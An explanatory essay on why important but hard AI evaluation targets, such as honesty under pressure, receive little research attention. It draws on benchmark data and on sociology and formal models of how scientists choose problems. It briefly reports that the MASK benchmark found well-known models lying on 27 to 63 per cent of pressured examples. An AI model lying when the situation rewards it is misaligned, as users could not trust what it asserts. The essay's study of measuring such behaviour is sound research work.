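# Why hard but important evaluation targets get neglected by researchers

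## What it means for an evaluation target to be neglected

Machine learning researchers compare their systems on shared tests called benchmarks. They split a dataset in two, let people do whatever they like with the training half, and rank the resulting models on the test half. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems dates the practice to the late 1950s and describes competition over such rankings as the main way the field has advanced. The choice of what to test therefore strongly influences what improves. Some properties of AI systems have benchmarks that thousands of people use, while others that matter at least as much have none, or one that few people use. Whether that is a mistake depends on how researchers ought to divide their effort, a question that other sciences face too.

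SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark. It asks a model to fix real software bugs and uses automatic tests to check whether the fixes work. Almost all leading developers report scores on it and on a few similar tests of general ability, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60 to nearly 100 per cent in one year, according to a summary of the survey by the news site The Decoder (2026).

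Evaluations of honesty under pressure test whether a model will assert something it believes to be false when the situation rewards it for doing so. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed honest model outputs among the problems ready for research. More than three years later, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) still found no honesty benchmark that was both large and applicable to every model, so they built one, which they describe in *The MASK Benchmark*. Stanford HAI's table of safety and responsible-AI benchmarks has nine rows, none for honesty under pressure, and most of its cells are empty. Of the seven models in the table, only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the nine benchmarks.

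An empty cell doesn't prove that nobody ran an evaluation. Stanford HAI points out that developers run internal tests but rarely disclose them in a form that outsiders can compare. Anthropic, for example, announced that its model Mythos 5 showed little misaligned behaviour, including deception, on the company's own automated assessment. This counts as some attention, but it doesn't give researchers elsewhere a common score to improve on.

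### Targets, benchmarks and scores

An evaluation target is a property of a system that researchers want to measure and improve. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems on that target. A target can have many benchmarks or none, and a benchmark may not measure the target it is named after. Ren and colleagues argue that many supposed tests of honesty, meaning whether a model says what it believes, really measured accuracy, meaning whether its beliefs are correct. Accuracy was a poor proxy, or easily measured substitute, for honesty. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60).

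Attention means the research effort a topic receives, usually counted in papers, citations, researchers or money. Adoption is narrower and means the use of a benchmark by people other than its makers. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of effort is expected to produce.

Three more terms describe ways a benchmark can fail to tell systems apart. The floor is the lowest score it can register. If a benchmark has 100 pass-or-fail tasks and a new method raises the chance of passing each one from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, the method is ten times better but will still score zero about nine times in ten. Saturation means that the top systems all score near the benchmark's ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with a formula that compares the gaps between top scores with the expected noise, and distinguishes it from stagnation. In stagnation,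 the top systems are just as hard to tell apart, but their scores are not near the ceiling. The systems may share a limitation, or the test may be too noisy or too coarse to register the differences between them. A stagnant benchmark can start distinguishing systems again when a new kind of model arrives.

### When low attention counts as neglect

Researchers neglect an evaluation target only when they give it much less attention than its importance and its chance of progress together would justify. Many important problems deserve little attention at a given moment because nobody could do anything useful about them.

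A simplified case shows how to check whether a target is neglected. Suppose that each doubling of effort on a target produces the same amount of further progress, and call that amount the target's tractability. Total benefit is then greatest when effort is proportional to importance times tractability. If two targets are equally important but the first is five times as tractable, the second should get one sixth of the effort, or about 17 per cent. A share below half is therefore not by itself evidence that the second target is neglected, but a share of 2 per cent would need explaining. Real returns won't follow such a simple rule, but any claim that a target is neglected needs some comparison of this kind.

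The ingredients come from a framework that is common among people who try to choose problems by their expected benefit. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, apply it to existential risk from AI, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. For them importance is the amount of risk reduced if work on the problem makes substantial progress, neglectedness is how underexplored the problem is, and tractability is the progress that additional resources would probably bring. Their "neglectedness" is thus a plain measure of low attention, with no judgement about whether the attention is *too* low. They rate twelve research problems from one to three on each factor, and call the ratings rough estimates. Five of the twelve:

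| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency (understanding a model's inner workings) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI (systems that work well with people and each other) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In these ratings, transparency was harder than cyberdefence but less neglected, the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty alone drove researchers away. Two people's judgement in 2022 is thin evidence, but it is enough to show that difficulty and neglect are separate properties.

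Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a problem more likely to be tractable if it already has measurable benchmarks and researchers are making progress on them. This is sensible advice for choosing a thesis topic, but it is circular as a test for neglect. A target that has never had any attention will have no benchmark and no progress, so it will look intractable. A fair test needs an estimate of tractability that doesn't depend on how many people have already worked on the problem.

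Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn against two misuses of the framework. The first is applying it to whole research communities, influential thinkers or grantmakers. They say it is suited to helping an individual decide where a little more effort would do the most good, given what everyone else is doing. If a whole community abandoned every crowded problem at once, those problems would become the neglected ones. The second misuse is dismissing a problem merely because other people already work on it, when the decision should depend on the product of all three factors. For an entire field, the question is whether total effort is in proportion to what the targets merit.

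### A causal chain and four rival explanations

The central claim about hard targets is that their neglect reinforces itself. The first attempts on a hard target produce no visible gain, so there is little to publish and few papers appear. Those papers collect few citations and give newcomers little to build on, so few researchers follow. With so few people working on the target, the methods don't improve, and the next attempt produces no gain either.

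For popular benchmarks, the same loop runs in the other direction. According to the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, a large body of software grew up around ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark central to the advances of the 2010s, and made each new model simpler and faster to develop. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things like frogs and trucks, appears in more than 15,000 papers. The tendency of already popular papers, topics or benchmarks to attract most of the new attention is called preferential attachment.

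This explanation depends on the difference between tractability and early visible progress, meaning a measurable gain that comes soon enough, and is large enough, for others to see and publish on. Ten years of steady work on a target might succeed but show nothing in the first year. If researchers respond to first-year results, then of two targets with equal importance and equal long-run tractability, the one that yields a quick result will attract and keep most of the researchers. If work on the slower target would not have succeeded, researchers are right to avoid it.

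The first rival explanation is that researchers are right to postpone the target until better tools exist. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a reason to think so. A problem with too many futuristic constraints may be beyond current methods, and they recommend working on simpler problems that share some of its features. Hendrycks, commenting in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, said that inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what an agent wants from how it behaves) was once very popular but had fallen out of favour, possibly because it was hard to make progress on. In that case researchers took up the problem and later moved away from it, which does not fit the chain.

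Waiting has drawbacks, however. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense according to which about 75 per cent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development, and they add that safety methods themselves need years of scrutiny before anyone should rely on them. This is a reason not to delay, but it doesn't show that early work would succeed. Researchers' behaviour once the tools arrive would distinguish postponement from the chain. If they were sensibly waiting, they should come back promptly, whereas under the chain the target stays neglected because nobody has a recent success to follow.

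A second possibility is that nobody knows how to measure the target. Stanford HAI gives fairness as an example, since a fairness score that suits a hiring tool may make no sense for a medical one. If measurement is the obstacle, researchers should use a sound new test even when the first scores on it are very low, whereas if the chain is right, they will leave it unused.

Honesty under pressure seems to fit the measurement explanation better than it fits the chain. Once Ren and colleagues had a test, MASK, the results were well above the floor. Ten well-known models lied on between 27 and 63 per cent of the examples, a wide enough spread to rank them, and simple interventions immediately brought some improvement. The delay came before the test existed. But devising a good test may itself be slow work with no early reward, in which case the chain could have caused that delay, and the MASK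 results can't rule this out.

The remaining two rival explanations are that the necessary data or access are missing and that developers have no incentive to report. These concern developers more than researchers at large. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) offer unusually good material on both in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They graded 186 reports that developers published with their models on seven kinds of social impact, from 0 for no mention to 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret. They graded 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, in the same way, and interviewed ten people who worked for developers.

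Only about 8 per cent of the developers' reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders had published almost nothing on the subject. Outsiders can't count a company's labellers. If lack of access holds them back, studies should appear soon after a company discloses information, however hard the topic. But Reuel and colleagues also blame a lack of reliable methods, so the example supports both explanations.

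Reporting on environmental impact is a clearer case. The average grade fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. The mix of developers changed over that period, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive models from the same company. Developers had shown that they could report these figures, so a loss of incentive, not difficulty of measurement, explains why they largely stopped. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If incentives are the cause, reporting should rise and fall with publicity or law even when the measurement stays equally difficult.

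Two explanations often predict the same thing. Toxic and otherwise sensitive content got the most consistent coverage of the seven impacts, and the interviewees said this was because it is easier to measure than the rest and because companies fear for their reputations. We can't determine from the grades which reason explains the coverage.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method settles which explanation is right. A mathematical model can prove that researchers who each pursue their own credit would leave a worthwhile target unstudied under stated assumptions, and can identify which assumption causes the neglect, but it can't show that real researchers satisfy those assumptions. Laboratory experiments come closer, because the experimenter can change how soon a reward arrives and hold everything else fixed, but volunteers in an hour-long session don't have their careers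 at stake.

Surveys and interviews reveal motives that don't appear in publications. But people may misjudge their own reasons or make them sound better, and samples tend to be small and unrepresentative. Reuel and colleagues, for instance, conducted ten interviews and got few responses from outside Europe and North America.

Citation and benchmark records cover whole fields over decades, and they show what researchers did rather than what they say they did. They are weaker evidence of causes. If easy topics are also the popular ones, a count of papers won't show which came first. Absences are especially hard to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that recent leading models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came without a score on MMLU, a once-standard multiple-choice exam on which top models now score above 90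 per cent. Saturation is the likely reason, but a developer may also leave out a score because of cost or marketing. The records also overrepresent benchmarks that became widely used. Akhtar and colleagues began with 190 benchmarks named in 61 documents from developers, and kept only those that had appeared in at least five reports and had current results for several models. That filter is reasonable for a study of saturation, but it removes nearly every benchmark that failed to catch on, and a study of neglect needs those most.

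Case histories can show whether attention came before or after the first visible gain. But historians tend to pick targets that eventually became famous, and targets that stayed neglected leave little to write about. The best evidence on causes comes from interventions, where someone changes a scoring rule or offers a prize and others observe whether researchers change what they work on. Even then, causes are hard to isolate because a prize brings money, publicity and often a new dataset all at once, and organisers seldom choose at random which targets receive one.

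## What interviews, laboratory observation and surveys show about choosing problems

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought scientists mostly work on problems they expect to be able to solve. In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he compares everyday research, which he calls normal science, with jigsaws and crosswords. Normal science is work within a framework of theories, instruments and model solutions that a field takes for granted.

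For Kuhn, a puzzle must have an assured solution and rules that limit which answers are acceptable and how to reach them, but it doesn't need to be important. Pressing problems, such as curing cancer or achieving a lasting peace, often aren't puzzles in his sense because they may have no solution, like a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two boxes. He also thought that a field's framework could cut researchers off from socially important problems that they can't state in its terms, and that this selectiveness is one reason normal science seems to progress so fast.

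The rules apply to measurement too. A physicist who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths of light must use optical theory to show that its readings are wavelengths, or colleagues may conclude that he has measured nothing. Researchers who build an honesty benchmark must similarly show that a bad score reflects lying rather than mistaken beliefs.

Early failure doesn't always drive researchers away, even on Kuhn's account. Eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some suggested changing the law of gravitation, but the field kept the law and continued working on the problem, and one of them succeeded in 1750. In the same century, scientists paid little attention to measurements of electrical attraction made with pan balances, which gave neither consistent nor simple results. Early results were poor in both cases, but the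 scientists working on the moon already trusted Newton's laws, so they had reason to expect a solution despite their failures.

If that reading is right, neglect should reinforce itself least where researchers have some independent reason for confidence, for instance because people already do well on the test. But Kuhn chose his cases to illustrate a thesis, and he didn't count how many problems scientists abandoned after a run of failures.

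The biologist Peter Medawar defended the habit of avoiding insoluble problems. Arthur Koestler had complained that scientists don't tackle the big, hard questions, according to a review on LibraryThing's page for *The Art of the Soluble*. Medawar replied, in a magazine piece that Today in Science History dates to June 1964, that if politics is the art of the possible, research is "the art of the soluble". In the longer passage quoted in Taylor's *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (1991), he said that good scientists "study the most important problems they think they can solve". He accepted that some of the most important problems in biology were therefore not yet on the agenda.

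For Medawar, importance counts only among problems that a scientist already thinks are soluble. If researchers wrongly believe a target is hopeless, its importance won't lead them to work on it. Medawar also said that nobody admires a scientist for failing at something beyond his competence.

In 1978 the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Thomas Gieryn published papers that made problem choice a subject in its own right. Zuckerman discussed it alongside the choice between theories. Gieryn looked at how scientists keep and change problems. In his view, they can start a new line of research without ending an old one. So a field can move away from a hard target without anyone quitting, if researchers keep a small project going and put their new effort elsewhere.

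### Making a problem doable

The sociologist Joan Fujimura argued in *Constructing Doable Problems in Cancer Research* (1987) that scientists make a problem doable by fitting together three levels of work: the experiment, the laboratory and the wider field. She used the idea again in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), for which she interviewed scientists, technicians and funders, observed university and company laboratories, and attended courses in tumour biology.

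First, someone must be able to turn the question into an experiment using existing techniques. Second, the laboratory must have the money, staff, skills and materials, or be able to get them fairly easily. Third, the result must satisfy an audience that matters, such as a funding agency or a journal. Scientists spend much of their time making these three fit together.

In one of Fujimura's cases, for example, a senior investigator had long studied how radiation turns cultured cells cancerous. When theories about cancer genes became popular, he wanted to know whether radiation altered those genes, and whether damaged cells took up a viral cancer gene more easily. His laboratory lacked the new DNA skills this required, so he sent a student to learn them in a laboratory nearby. This gave the student a marketable skill and the investigator a new line of research that others were eager to hear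 about.

Several of the rival explanations for neglected AI evaluations describe a failure at one of these levels. Without a sound test of honesty, there was no experiment to run. Outsiders who want to study data labellers' working conditions lack access, which is a problem at the laboratory level. A developer's managers may not be an interested audience for an evaluation that doesn't help sell a product. Fixing a failure at one level won't help much if there is still a failure at another.

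### How a package produced a bandwagon

Kuhn used cancer as an example of the kind of problem that often isn't a puzzle. Between the mid-1970s and 1984, molecular biologists and tumour virologists turned part of the cancer problem into many puzzles. Fujimura calls the result a bandwagon, meaning that many people, laboratories and organisations committed their resources to one approach.

Until the mid-1970s, researchers had no way to test theories of cancer at the molecular level. In 1973 molecular biologists joined DNA from two species, and by 1977 they could copy genes inside bacteria and sequence them much faster than before. But only specialists could use these methods efficiently.

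Standardisation changed that, as researchers published manuals of laboratory "recipes", companies sold enzymes and other materials by mail order, and machines took over tasks that had once been thesis projects. Separating DNA fragments by size took "golden hands" at a centrifuge until suppliers sold standard equipment for the job. Walter Gilbert, a co-inventor of one sequencing method, described a student new to sequencing who correctly worked out about 1,000 bases in seven months.

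Oncogene theory gave researchers a basis for choosing which genes to study, which the techniques did not provide. It held that cancer starts when certain normal genes turn into cancer-causing ones, called oncogenes. Its proponents claimed it could unify earlier work on viruses, chemicals, radiation and hormones. With what Fujimura calls a standardised package of theory and techniques, researchers knew which gene to manipulate, how to manipulate it and how to interpret the outcome.

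The proponents then promoted it by publishing lists of open questions that other laboratories could answer with the new methods, and in 1984 they started annual meetings. They also gave away probes, pieces of DNA used to locate a particular gene. One laboratory had a technician working full time on requests for probes before it handed its stocks to a non-profit repository.

Different groups took up the package for different reasons. Tumour virologists needed a way to study human cancer, because critics had attacked their field for its lack of results there. The National Cancer Institute needed to justify the almost one billion dollars it had spent on its Viral Cancer Program, and its director found oncogenes easy to explain to Congress. Students got projects with an obvious next step: identify a protein, copy its gene, then sequence it. One student said his professor had told him to go for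 it because the funding was there.

By 1984 so many jobs, grants, suppliers and trained people depended on the approach that newcomers joined mainly because others had. The National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. The agency created the category only in 1983, so some of that growth may be due to better labelling. Its spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research, which it had tracked for longer, rose from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

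Fujimura's interviews support the idea that early visible progress matters separately from long-run tractability. One researcher attributed the surge to a productive method and quick results. A senior investigator said that new assistant professors need preliminary data to win a grant but have very little money to produce it, so they avoid the fundamental, very difficult problems and make a small contribution to the bandwagon. He thought this was bad for science. A tumour virologist said that funders would refuse a project if its applicants told them not to expect progress within five years.

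However, determined funders can evidently keep people working on a hard problem for a long time. The Viral Cancer Program began in 1964 and received heavy funding for more than a decade, although it was producing little for human cancer. A review committee criticised it severely in 1974, but the institute didn't break it up until 1980.

Other approaches to cancer lost out, though cancer as a whole was not short of attention. The institute's director said chemotherapy research, for example, had shrunk by about 30 per cent in six years. He gave scientific reasons for the cut, and Fujimura didn't try to judge whether the work deserved more. Popularity could also draw effort away from the original goal. A researcher said of sequencing one more gene, "It may not solve the cancer problem, but it will give some information."

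### Why shared code makes a benchmark a package

A benchmark with shared code has similar parts. The dataset corresponds to the mail-order probes, the scoring program to the laboratory instrument, and the published training code to the manual. The accepted meaning of the score, such as skill at fixing software, corresponds to the theory, because people use it to decide what to improve and how to interpret an improvement. The software built around ImageNet made new models easier to develop in this way.

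Such a package helps at all three of Fujimura's levels. A student can design an experiment by changing one component of someone else's system. The laboratory needs computing power but doesn't have to collect data or invent a scoring rule. Reviewers already know the benchmark, so a higher score needs little explanation.

The comparison doesn't hold for a benchmark on which every system scores near zero. Sequencing a gene produced a useful sequence even if the gene turned out to have nothing to do with cancer. Shared code makes it easier for a student to try ten ideas on such a benchmark, but however good the code is, all ten may score zero, which wouldn't show which ideas were better. We should therefore expect packages to draw people to hard targets mainly when the scoring can register small gains.

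This expectation rests on an analogy with one field. Fujimura calls it an empirical question whether packages of theory and methods matter as much in other bandwagons. In her case, good tools, an exciting theory, new money and quick results all arrived within a few years, so more observation in the same laboratories could not separate their effects. She also chose an approach that had already spread, and a study of how much packaging contributes would need to include well-made packages that nobody adopted.

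### Which hypotheses scientists say they would pursue

Surveys can cover more fields than laboratory observation can. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the quality of AI-generated hypotheses in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, but they also collected unusually detailed data on what makes scientists want to pursue one.

Bao and colleagues started from 121,640 preprints (papers posted before formal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted the central puzzle and background from each paper, and 26 models proposed hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. Bao and colleagues then sent each author five of these hypotheses. After a test of their understanding of the criteria, the authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility (whether one could design a concrete experiment to test it),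 probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it in a future paper.

Of 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (about 6 per cent) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Respondents resembled non-respondents in academic age, publications, citations and earlier work involving AI. Weighting the answers to correct for the remaining differences barely changed the results. The two groups could still differ in ways nobody recorded, such as curiosity about AI.

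Because some people rate everything highly, Bao and colleagues compared each rating with the same scientist's average. When a scientist rated a hypothesis one point more probable than usual, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher, with the other ratings held constant. The difference was 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A hypothesis would therefore need about two and a half extra points of novelty to offset one point less of probability.

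Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, although they rated these as less novel. The preference remained after Bao and colleagues accounted for all three ratings, so scientists seem to favour familiar ideas for reasons beyond how likely or practical they look. Together, the factors in their model explained about 40 per cent of the variation in willingness.

Probability mattered in every field, but more in biology and medicine than in the social sciences. Each extra point of probability went with 0.33 more points of willingness in biology and medicine, and 0.27 in the social sciences. Chemistry, at 0.29, did not differ significantly from the social sciences. The fields showed no clear differences in the weight they gave to novelty or feasibility. Bao and colleagues suggest that probability matters more in the life sciences because failed experiments cost more there.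 This is plausible, but they didn't compare expensive projects with cheap ones. Biologists and social scientists may also use the nine-point scale differently.

Respondents could say they would pursue an idea without having to do the work, and they knew that the ideas came from AI. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the ideas, even though they didn't rate them any lower. More important for the question of neglect, every hypothesis grew out of a problem on which the respondent had already written a paper. The survey by Bao and colleagues therefore measures preferences among ideas *within* a chosen problem and can't show why people drop a problem or never dare to start on it. Machine learning researchers were also largely missing, because the sample left out the main preprint server for computer science and mathematics.

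Scientists' explanations of why they chose their problems may not be very reliable. According to *How to choose a good scientific problem* (2009), scientists seldom discuss the subject openly, and this silence can lead them to pick whatever will get them a publication in a valued journal and then a job. Someone who has never had to give a reason may make one up for an interviewer.

### When preferring likely successes is sound judgement

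Bao and colleagues interpret the weight on probability as risk aversion, but it could just as well be good sense. Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent 30 years at Bell Telephone Laboratories, observes in *Choosing the problem* that nobody there, as far as he knew, worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity. Success would have been enormously valuable, but nobody had any idea how to begin. Hamming doesn't consider a problem important unless someone has a good way to attack it.

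Simple arithmetic supports him. If two hypotheses would be equally valuable if true, a scientist who cares only about expected benefit should choose the likelier one, so that choice doesn't show risk aversion. A risk-averse scientist might choose a project with an 80 per cent chance of a result worth 1 unit over one with a 20 per cent chance of a result worth 10, accepting an expected benefit of 0.8 instead of 2 for the sake of safety. Bao and colleagues never asked how valuable each hypothesis would be if true, and novelty is a poor substitute, since a new idea can be trivial. We would expect the coefficients they found both from cautious careerists and from people who are good at choosing problems.

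Still, testing a hypothesis that is probably true won't necessarily be useful. If a scientist is already 90 per cent sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, a decisive experiment yields less than half the information it would at even odds, on the standard mathematical measure. To a scientist who wants to learn as much as possible, a hypothesis should become less appealing as its probability rises above 50 per cent. Bao and colleagues fitted a straight line, so their analysis can't show whether appeal falls beyond that point.

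A scientist who needs publications still has a reason to prefer the 90 per cent hypothesis. Bao and colleagues examined papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that 74 per cent of abstracts in medicine and 77 per cent in the social sciences contained no statement that an effect, relationship or difference was absent. If journals are less interested in findings of absence, it is sensible for a scientist to choose hypotheses that will probably be confirmed, even when the field would learn more from a test with a less predictable result.

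## Formal models of problem choice and a laboratory test

Researchers can each choose a problem sensibly and still be badly divided among problems as a group. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) used simple mathematics to work out when this happens. In his main example, chemists can look for the structure of an important molecule by X-ray crystallography or by building models by guesswork. Everybody agrees that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses them, and the structure remains unsolved.

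### How competition for credit can spread researchers out

Kitcher gives each method a return function, the chance that the method produces the answer when n people use it. In one version the chance is p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the highest chance the method can reach and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as people are added. Each new person adds less than the one before. For N chemists and two methods with the same k but p₁ > p₂, Kitcher shows that the best number to put on the better method is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / (2k).

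Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and the chance of success is at most 60 per cent with X-rays and 30 per cent with models. The formula puts 57 chemists on X-rays and 43 on models. Their chance of finding the structure is then 83 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if everyone uses X-rays. This assumes, as Kitcher does to keep the algebra short, that the two methods can't both succeed.

Competition for credit can bring the chemists close to the best division between methods without anyone assigning them. Kitcher asked whether people with "baser motives" might do more for their field than people who only want the truth. According to the forum post *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, he concluded that a group of greedy scientists can do better. The example assumes that everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of getting the credit. A chemist using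 X-rays has a 0.6 per cent chance of it, while the first one to switch to models has about 1.5 per cent. Chemists keep switching until 72 are on X-rays and 28 on models. This gives them an 81 per cent chance of finding the structure, which is close to the best possible, although none of them was aiming for that.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, makes a similar case for the priority rule, which gives credit to the first person to make a discovery and little or none to anyone else, however close they were. He argues that the rule divides resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible, and that it is especially suitable where a second success adds little to the first. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this argument assumes findings will replicate, and that the rule discourages anyone from checking. The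 objection matters for AI evaluations because, if one team reports that its training method makes a model more honest, a second team's confirmation may be very valuable, but the priority rule gives the second team little reason to attempt it.

Competition works less well with Kitcher's other return function, which rises slowly at first, speeds up once a method has a critical mass of people, and then levels off. Suppose each method needs 40 people to reach its full potential. The 100 chemists could fully staff both methods and have a 90 per cent chance of success. But if they all start on X-rays, the first to switch to models has only about a 0.06 per cent chance of getting the credit, a tenth of what he had before. At least 14 chemists would have to switch together before any of them gained. Without some way to coordinate, no one switches and the chance of success remains at 60 per cent.

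A hard evaluation target may well have returns of this second kind, if people need shared tools and a few partial results before anyone can make much progress. But the need for a critical mass can also be a good reason to leave a target alone. If each method needed all 100 people to reach its full potential, splitting them evenly would succeed 45 per cent of the time, while putting everyone on X-rays would succeed 60 per cent of the time.

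### When sharing partial results deters entry

Kitcher's chemists all work on the same molecule. Real scientists can also decline to join a race and carry on with their ordinary research, and *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models that choice. Entering the race takes a fixed amount of preparation, such as learning a technique or equipping a laboratory, and a scientist who enters gives up everyday work until somebody wins. The winner takes the whole reward. A scientist's speed depends on their "scientific capital", which covers ability, money, staff and connections. In the equilibrium that Bergstrom and colleagues consider most plausible, the scientists with the most capital enter and the rest stay out.

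They then divide the problem into stages and let scientists publish each stage separately. In their example, a bacterium from songbirds has begun to infect domestic ducks and geese, and two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, could find out why. The first stage, sequencing genomes, has a reward of 60 and an entry cost of 1. The second, working out the biochemical mechanism, has a reward of 30 and an entry cost of 6. The stages are equally difficult. Daniela has 10 units of scientific capital and Elton has 6, so he has a 6 in 16 chance of winning any stage that both enter.

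Both enter the first stage, and whoever solves it publishes at once. In the second stage, the reward of 30 is worth 15 between them after subtracting the everyday work they would give up. Elton's expected share is about 5.6, less than the entry cost, so he drops out and Daniela continues alone. If only a complete solution were publishable, the combined reward would be large enough to keep him in the race to the end.

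The microbiologists take an average of 2.44 units of time to reach a full solution when they publish partial results and 2.31 when they don't, even though secrecy means that both may have to solve the first stage. Bergstrom and colleagues also report higher social welfare with secrecy, 55.28 against 51.03, but their stated parameters don't produce those totals. Counting both scientists' entry costs and lost everyday work, welfare is about 45 with secrecy and 54 with sharing. The faster solution would make up for the extra losses under secrecy only if the benefit to society were about nine times what they assume. The example therefore shows that open publication can drive people away from a stage with higher entry costs and less credit, and so delay the solution a little, but it doesn't show that openness does harm overall.

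Something similar could happen with a new benchmark, where the paper that introduces the test is a publishable first stage and raising the scores is the second. If the first stage brings a good reward for little effort and the second takes a lot of effort, we would expect many new tests and few people trying to raise the scores on them.

### Why rewards for hard work discourage risk

In these models, a scientist whose project fails loses time and money, but the failure reveals nothing about the scientist. Gross and Bergstrom, in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), consider what colleagues can infer from failure. Scientists in their model choose how hard to work and how risky a project to take on. They dislike hard work but don't mind risk in itself. Riskier projects are less likely to yield publishable results, but those results are more valuable on average. Working harder makes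 publication more likely.

The scientific community rewards its members with jobs, money and prestige, out of a budget that grows with the field's total output. Colleagues elsewhere can read a scientist's publications, but they can't see how many hours a project took or how risky it was. Like most people, scientists dislike uncertainty about their livelihoods.

If effort were visible, the community could give the same reward to everyone who worked as agreed, regardless of the results. Scientists would then lose nothing by failing, and they would take the amount of risk that produces the most science for that amount of work. Gross and Bergstrom show that this holds even if nobody can see how risky the projects are.

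When effort is hidden, scientists have no reason to work if publication and failure are rewarded equally, so the community has to reward publication more. But risky projects often fail even when the scientist works hard, so this premium makes them less attractive. The community wants to encourage risk-taking but not idleness, and an empty result is evidence of both.

Very large rewards for major discoveries would restore the incentive to take risks, but they would also leave many hard-working people with almost nothing. Gross and Bergstrom argue that scientists choose more equal rewards and accept slower progress because they largely set their own norms for hiring and prestige.

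In their numerical example, the chance of publishing is effort times (1 − risk), and the average value of a published result equals the risk. Output is greatest at full effort and a risk of one half, where it is 0.25 per scientist. Under the rewards that scientists prefer, it is 0.203, about 19 per cent lower, because they put in less effort and take less risk. A planner who cared only about output could get 0.25, but the scientists would be worse off.

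Gross and Bergstrom's proof that scientists take too little risk covers only the case in which effort affects just the chance of publishing. For the more realistic case, in which effort also improves what scientists publish, they give a second numerical example and argue that the result should usually hold. They also assume that all scientists are alike and that each does a single project. A scientist with several projects can balance a risky one with safer ones, which should weaken the effect. The model doesn't apply to fields like high-energy physics, where large teams can see whether their members are working.

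It does seem to apply to a benchmark on which every system scores near zero. A student who spends a year on such a test and still scores zero can't easily show a hiring committee that the year was well spent. On a benchmark that registers small gains, even a modest improvement is some evidence of work, so the student has a reason to prefer that benchmark even if both targets are equally tractable in the long run.

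Gross and Bergstrom suggest that Registered Reports might help. In this format a journal reviews a study's design and agrees to publish the results whatever they are, so a scientist who gets a null result can still publish it. But reviewers must approve the design first, and they may reject ideas that depart from what most of the field believes.

### How selection could favour risk-taking labs

The scientists in these models all calculate what is good for them. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), the philosopher O'Connor drops this assumption and asks which kinds of lab would spread if successful labs trained the next generation of lab heads. Her simulations start with 100 labs, each equally likely to be conservative or risk-taking. A conservative lab succeeds 80 per cent of the time and earns 1 unit of credit per success. Risk-taking labs succeed much less often, at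 rates that differ from lab to lab, but earn between 2 and 20 units per success, depending on the simulation.

In each round, the program closes the oldest lab in a random sample. It then draws another random sample, and the lab with the most credit in that sample produces a new lab to replace the closed one. For each combination of settings, O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds each.

Risk-taking often took over, even when risky labs earned less on average than conservative ones. In one set of simulations, a risky success was worth 7 units. A typical risk-taking lab initially earned about 0.36 units per round, while a conservative lab could expect 0.8. But the best risk-taking labs could expect up to 1.26, and the best labs are the ones whose students get jobs. The effect was stronger when more labs competed for each opening, because only the very top labs reproduced, and those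 tended to be risk-takers. This goes against the common view that competition for jobs makes science more cautious.

The result depends on whether students can repeat their supervisor's success. If a new risk-taking lab inherits its parent's success rate, a few successful lineages of risk-taking labs spread through the field. If its rate is instead drawn at random, because students can't repeat the supervisor's breakthrough, conservative labs usually come to dominate. O'Connor thinks success in risky science is often hard to pass on. A student of Einstein can't count on matching his discoveries, whereas a student of an economist who models household bargaining can build more such models.

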